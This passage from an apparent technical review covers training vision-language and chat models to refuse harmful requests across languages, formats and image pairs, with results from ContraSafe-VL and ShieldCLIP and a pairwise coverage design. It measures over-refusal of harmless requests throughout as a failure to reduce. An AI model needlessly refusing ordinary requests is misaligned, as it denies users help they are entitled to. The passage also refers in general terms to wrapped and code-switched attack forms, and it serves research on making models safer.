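| 5% | 0% | 22% |
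| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every version used the same 394 refusals, so only the amount of ordinary conversation changed. When refusals made up 2% of the data, there were about 19,300 ordinary conversations, and when they made up 30%, there were only about 900. A few hundred refusals closed the gap for new behaviours, but the model needed far more harmless examples to learn when not to refuse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected that more data could improve the balance.

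The ordinary conversations were general ones rather than harmless questions about the past. Using such questions might have preserved usefulness more efficiently by teaching the model that the past tense alone is no reason to refuse. Nikkumbh and colleagues also added refusals without matching harmless examples, and over-refusal rose there too.

### Matched pairs that reverse the answer

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in more forms teaches it to recognise familiar harm. When the harm comes from a combination of inputs, the model also needs examples in which one input stays the same but a change in the other changes the correct response.

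Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, built 10,115 pairs of pictures, each pair sharing one question that is safe with only one of the pictures. They started with a question that was harmless as text, then used an image-editing model to add danger to a picture or remove it. Three judge models voted on the result, and the researchers kept a pair only if the vote differed between the two pictures.

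Some pictures were edited from safe to unsafe, and others from unsafe to safe. If all the unsafe pictures had been edited, a model could have learned to look for traces of editing instead of danger.

#### A loss that compares two pictures

Ordinary DPO compares two answers to the same input. Wu and colleagues added a second term that compares the same answer under two pictures:

L = −log σ(β · [r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q)])

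Here q is the question, y is a good answer for picture m, and m′ is the other picture. The reward r is high when training has made the answer more likely than it was in the starting model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the training.

For example, the question might be "How much of this should I give a toddler?", with a photograph of cleaning fluid as m and one of fruit juice as m′. If y is a warning, the loss falls as the warning becomes more probable with the cleaning fluid than with the juice. A model that ignores the pictures gets the same r for both, so its loss stays at −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69. If β times the difference in r reaches 3, the loss falls to about 0.05. The model is also trained in the other direction, to make an ordinary answer more probable with the juice than with the cleaning fluid.

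This prevents a model from relying on the text alone. In the additive model from the theory section, the text contributes the same amount to both rewards and cancels out:

[a(m) + b(q)] − [a(m′) + b(q)] = a(m) − a(m′)

But a model that looks only at the picture can still make a(m) − a(m′) large. It could satisfy this term by warning about every bottle of cleaning fluid, even when someone asks what the bottle is. Adding a second, harmless question for each pair of pictures would prevent this, as in the groups of four that Zhang and colleagues used to test probes. ContraSafe-VL includes 14,310 other safe examples, which may partly serve this purpose.

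#### Results and their limits

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned three models on good answers from their dataset. They then trained copies with preference data from ContraSafe-VL or from one of four other datasets. Average safety scores across eight tests were:

| Model | Original | Best other dataset | ContraSafe-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71.5% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 80.8% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
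| Qwen3-VL 8B | 92.0% | 95.3% | 96.4% |

ContraSafe-VL beat the best alternative on all three models, but by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Average scores on three general tests stayed within a point of the original models' scores. For Qwen2-VL, over-refusal was 4.1% after training on 1,000 preference examples, rose to 8.9% with 20,000 and fell to 6.3% with the full set of 53,101. Safety improved little after 20,000, so the remaining data may have mainly reduced needless refusals.

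To test the effect of the matched pairs, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL without the pairs or the term in the training objective that uses them. This worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal, but it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the data and how much from the objective. The balance was also worse when they kept the pairs but replaced the contrasting picture with a random crop of the original, so the model learns more from a change that affects the meaning than from an arbitrary one.

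The judge probably missed many failures. It rated 98.2% of the original Qwen3-VL's answers on SIUO as harmless, whereas Xiao and colleagues counted 46.7% of that model's SIUO answers as unsafe. A judge that looks for harmful content could easily pass a friendly answer that overlooks a danger. Because scores were already so high, the tests could show little improvement from matched pairs on harm from combination, the problem those pairs suit best.

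#### Separate labels for each part

Training data can also mislead a model when a whole pair is treated as harmful but only one part is. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) studied this in CLIP, which converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. Image generators and vision-language models use these embeddings to interpret their inputs.

They had models rewrite ordinary captions around harmful subjects and generate matching pictures. Many results were less harmful than intended. A caption about fraud, for example, might produce a picture of an ordinary office. They therefore labelled the text and the picture separately and trained on each of the four safety states differently:

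| Text | Picture | Share of generated pairs | Main aim of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Keep both embeddings close to the originals |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | Change the text embedding and preserve the picture |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | Change the picture embedding and preserve the text |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | Move both towards safe versions and keep them consistent with each other |

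Labeling every generated pair "unsafe" would have mislabeled at least one part in 47.7% of them. Poppi and colleagues measured the effect of such labels by giving CLIP unsafe text and checking how often it retrieved a harmful picture. The rate was 3.5% with the four states, 11.8% when they treated mixed pairs as wholly unsafe, and 14.1% when they treated every generated part as unsafe. The model thus retrieved harmful pictures more often with coarser labels, even though those labels marked more of the data as unsafe.

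Training settings that put more weight on removing harm reduced the retrieval rate to 1.5%, but an image generator using the model then produced lower-quality pictures.

ShieldCLIP changes embeddings, so its results don't show how a chat model would learn to refuse. It also labels each part separately, so the cleaning fluid and the question about the toddler would both count as safe, and training would preserve their embeddings. A dataset that covers harm arising from the combination needs a third label for the pair, as VLSU has.

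### The same answer across different forms

When only the form of a request changes, the correct decision stays the same, and a developer can train for that directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind described a method for this in 2025, called consistency training. It uses the model's own response to a plain prompt as the target for an altered version:

1. Give the model a plain request and record its answer.
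2. Put the same request in another form, for example by adding a wrapper.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the altered request.

Another version of the method matches the model's activations, instead of its answers, on the two prompts. Neither version needs people to write new refusals, and the training targets stay up to date because they come from the current model. The researchers used consistency training to make models less sensitive to text wrapped around a request and to hints about what a user wants to hear.

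The method could suit code-switching well. A model that refuses a harmful request in English can learn to refuse it when half of it is in German. The target response may need adjusting, since the user might want a reply in German or in both languages.

Consistency also preserves mistakes. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, perfect consistency would produce the same rate on the altered ones. Needless refusals would carry over too. A developer should therefore check the answers to plain requests before using them as targets.

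Consistency training reinforces the wrong response when a change to the input alters its meaning. For example, if the recorded answer explains how much juice to give a toddler and the altered picture shows cleaning fluid instead of juice, training would make a dangerous answer more likely. By contrast, the loss in ContraSafe-VL pushes the responses to the two pictures apart.

Some changes that seem to affect only the form of a request also change who is making it. Consistency training that pairs a user's instruction with the same words in a supplier's email would weaken the instruction hierarchy. Before pairing any two inputs, a developer needs to check that a careful person would respond to both the same way.

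### Covering every pair of settings

Suppose a developer wants safety data in six languages, four formats, three modality settings and five wrapper settings, one of which is no wrapper. The number of combinations is

6 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 360

With 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples for each combination, the dataset would need 72,000 examples. Software testers often reduce the number of combinations by using pairwise coverage, which requires every two settings to appear together at least once. For instance, Hindi must appear with code, with images and with each wrapper, but not with every combination of the three.

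The minimum is at least 30, because the six languages and five wrappers alone form 30 pairs. A simple rule achieves it. Number the languages i = 0 to 5 and the wrappers j = 0 to 4, use each language with each wrapper once, and choose the other settings by

format = remainder of (i + j) divided by 4

modality = remainder of (i + 2j) divided by 3

For example, language 2 and wrapper 3 go with format 1 and modality 2. The 30 combinations include all 119 possible pairs of settings. At 200 examples per combination, they need 6,000 examples, while covering all 360 possible combinations would need 72,000.

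The case for using this design in safety training is an inference from theory and from the results on writing skills, not an experimental finding. If each setting added a separate amount to a model's score, 15 well-chosen combinations would be enough to determine the scores for all 360, and these 30 are also enough. If pairs of settings had effects too, the score would have 86 independent terms, and 30 combinations could not determine them all. Including Hindi with code once would therefore not be enough to learn exactly what that pairing changes.

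Pairwise coverage also misses several kinds of variation:

- **Larger combinations.** The design includes 120 of the 342 possible sets of three settings, or 35%. Covering all of them takes at least 120 combinations. Inputs that combine image, audio and text may also need extra examples, as the results of Pan and colleagues suggest.
- **Mixed languages.** The six language settings are all pure. Adding the 15 possible two-language mixtures raises the total to 1,260 combinations and the pairwise minimum to 105.
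- **Arrangement.** Two prompts can use the same settings but differ in which words are in which language, or in how deeply an instruction is nested. Zhou and colleagues found that translating the harmful content mattered much more than translating the request wording.
- **Meaning.** A photograph and a question can be harmless or dangerous together in exactly the same format. No list of formats covers that difference.

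The topics also need to vary within each combination, so that the format alone doesn't predict whether to refuse.

### A training recipe and the support for each step

A developer can combine these methods, but needs to keep some combinations out of training to test whether the methods worked. The 330 combinations outside the pairwise design can show whether a model handles new combinations of pairs it saw in training. For a harder test, the developer can remove one pair from training completely. Leaving out Hindi with code, for example, excludes 15 of the 360 combinations, while Hindi and code each still appear in training without the other.

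The number of test requests matters too. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 independent harmful requests, its true rate of harmful answers is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of giving none. After 30 requests without a harmful answer, the same reasoning rules out only rates above about 10%.

| Step | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
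| Cover each pure kind, and check comprehension as well as refusal | Good for languages, moderate for modalities | MSafeTemp improved three models in languages absent from training, but image and audio results vary more |
| Give each harmful example a harmless counterpart in the same form | Moderate | More harmless data reduced over-refusal in several studies, but few isolate the value of close counterparts |
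| Add the combinations that users send most often | Good for those combinations | Training with wrapped requests greatly reduced unsafe answers to wrapped requests |
| Choose the remaining combinations by pairwise coverage | Inference | Additive theory and the results on writing skills favour varied combinations |
| Use consistency training where only the form changes | Moderate for wrappers, inference for other mixtures | The method directly targets the difference between two forms |
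| Use matched pairs where the combination changes the meaning | Moderate | ContraSafe-VL improved safety with little loss of ability, but its judge may miss absent warnings |
| Vary both the picture and the question in groups of four | Inference | The groups block shortcuts in tests of probes, and the same logic applies to training |
| Test harmful and harmless requests in combinations kept out of training | Good, as a matter of logic | Results on combinations in the training data can't measure carry-over |
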